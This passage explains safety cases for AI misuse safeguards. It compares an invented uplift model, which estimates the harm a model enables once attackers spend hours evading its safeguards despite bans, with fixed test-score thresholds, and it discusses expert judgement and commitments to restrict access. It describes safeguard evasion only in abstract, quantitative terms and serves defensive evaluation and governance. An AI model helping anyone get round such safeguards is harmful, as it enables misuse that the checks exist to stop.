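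A case-by-case argument can take account of the whole system, including bans, repairs and the patience of attackers, which a single test score leaves out. But it depends heavily on expert judgement. In the example safety case, expert assessment is the only evidence that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions and parameters are conservative. Small differences in judgement can change the result. If experts replaced 200 with 250 in the invented example's formula for novices' patience, the uplift with 500 hours of evasion would rise from $44 million to about $90 million, and the assistant would fail instead of passing.

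Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when a conclusion depends on its details. They also warn that if developers make every assumption pessimistic, the evaluations may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate.

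The two approaches overlap more than this dispute suggests, since the example safety case also has a fixed threshold, T. The main disagreement is whether to set the threshold on a test score, which is easy to check but only loosely related to harm, or on expected harm, which is what people care about but which nobody can observe directly.

A developer can use the argument to set a threshold for restricting access. In the invented example, the uplift reaches $50 million when evasion takes about 489 hours, including bans. The developer could publish the 489-hour figure and its reasoning before release, and commit to restricting access if any tester gets through the requests in less time. Experts would still have chosen the assumptions, but before seeing the result, and outsiders could check whether the developer kept its word. The developer could also start with a simple test such as FAR.AI's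 Minimal Standard, and reject any model that fails it without further argument.
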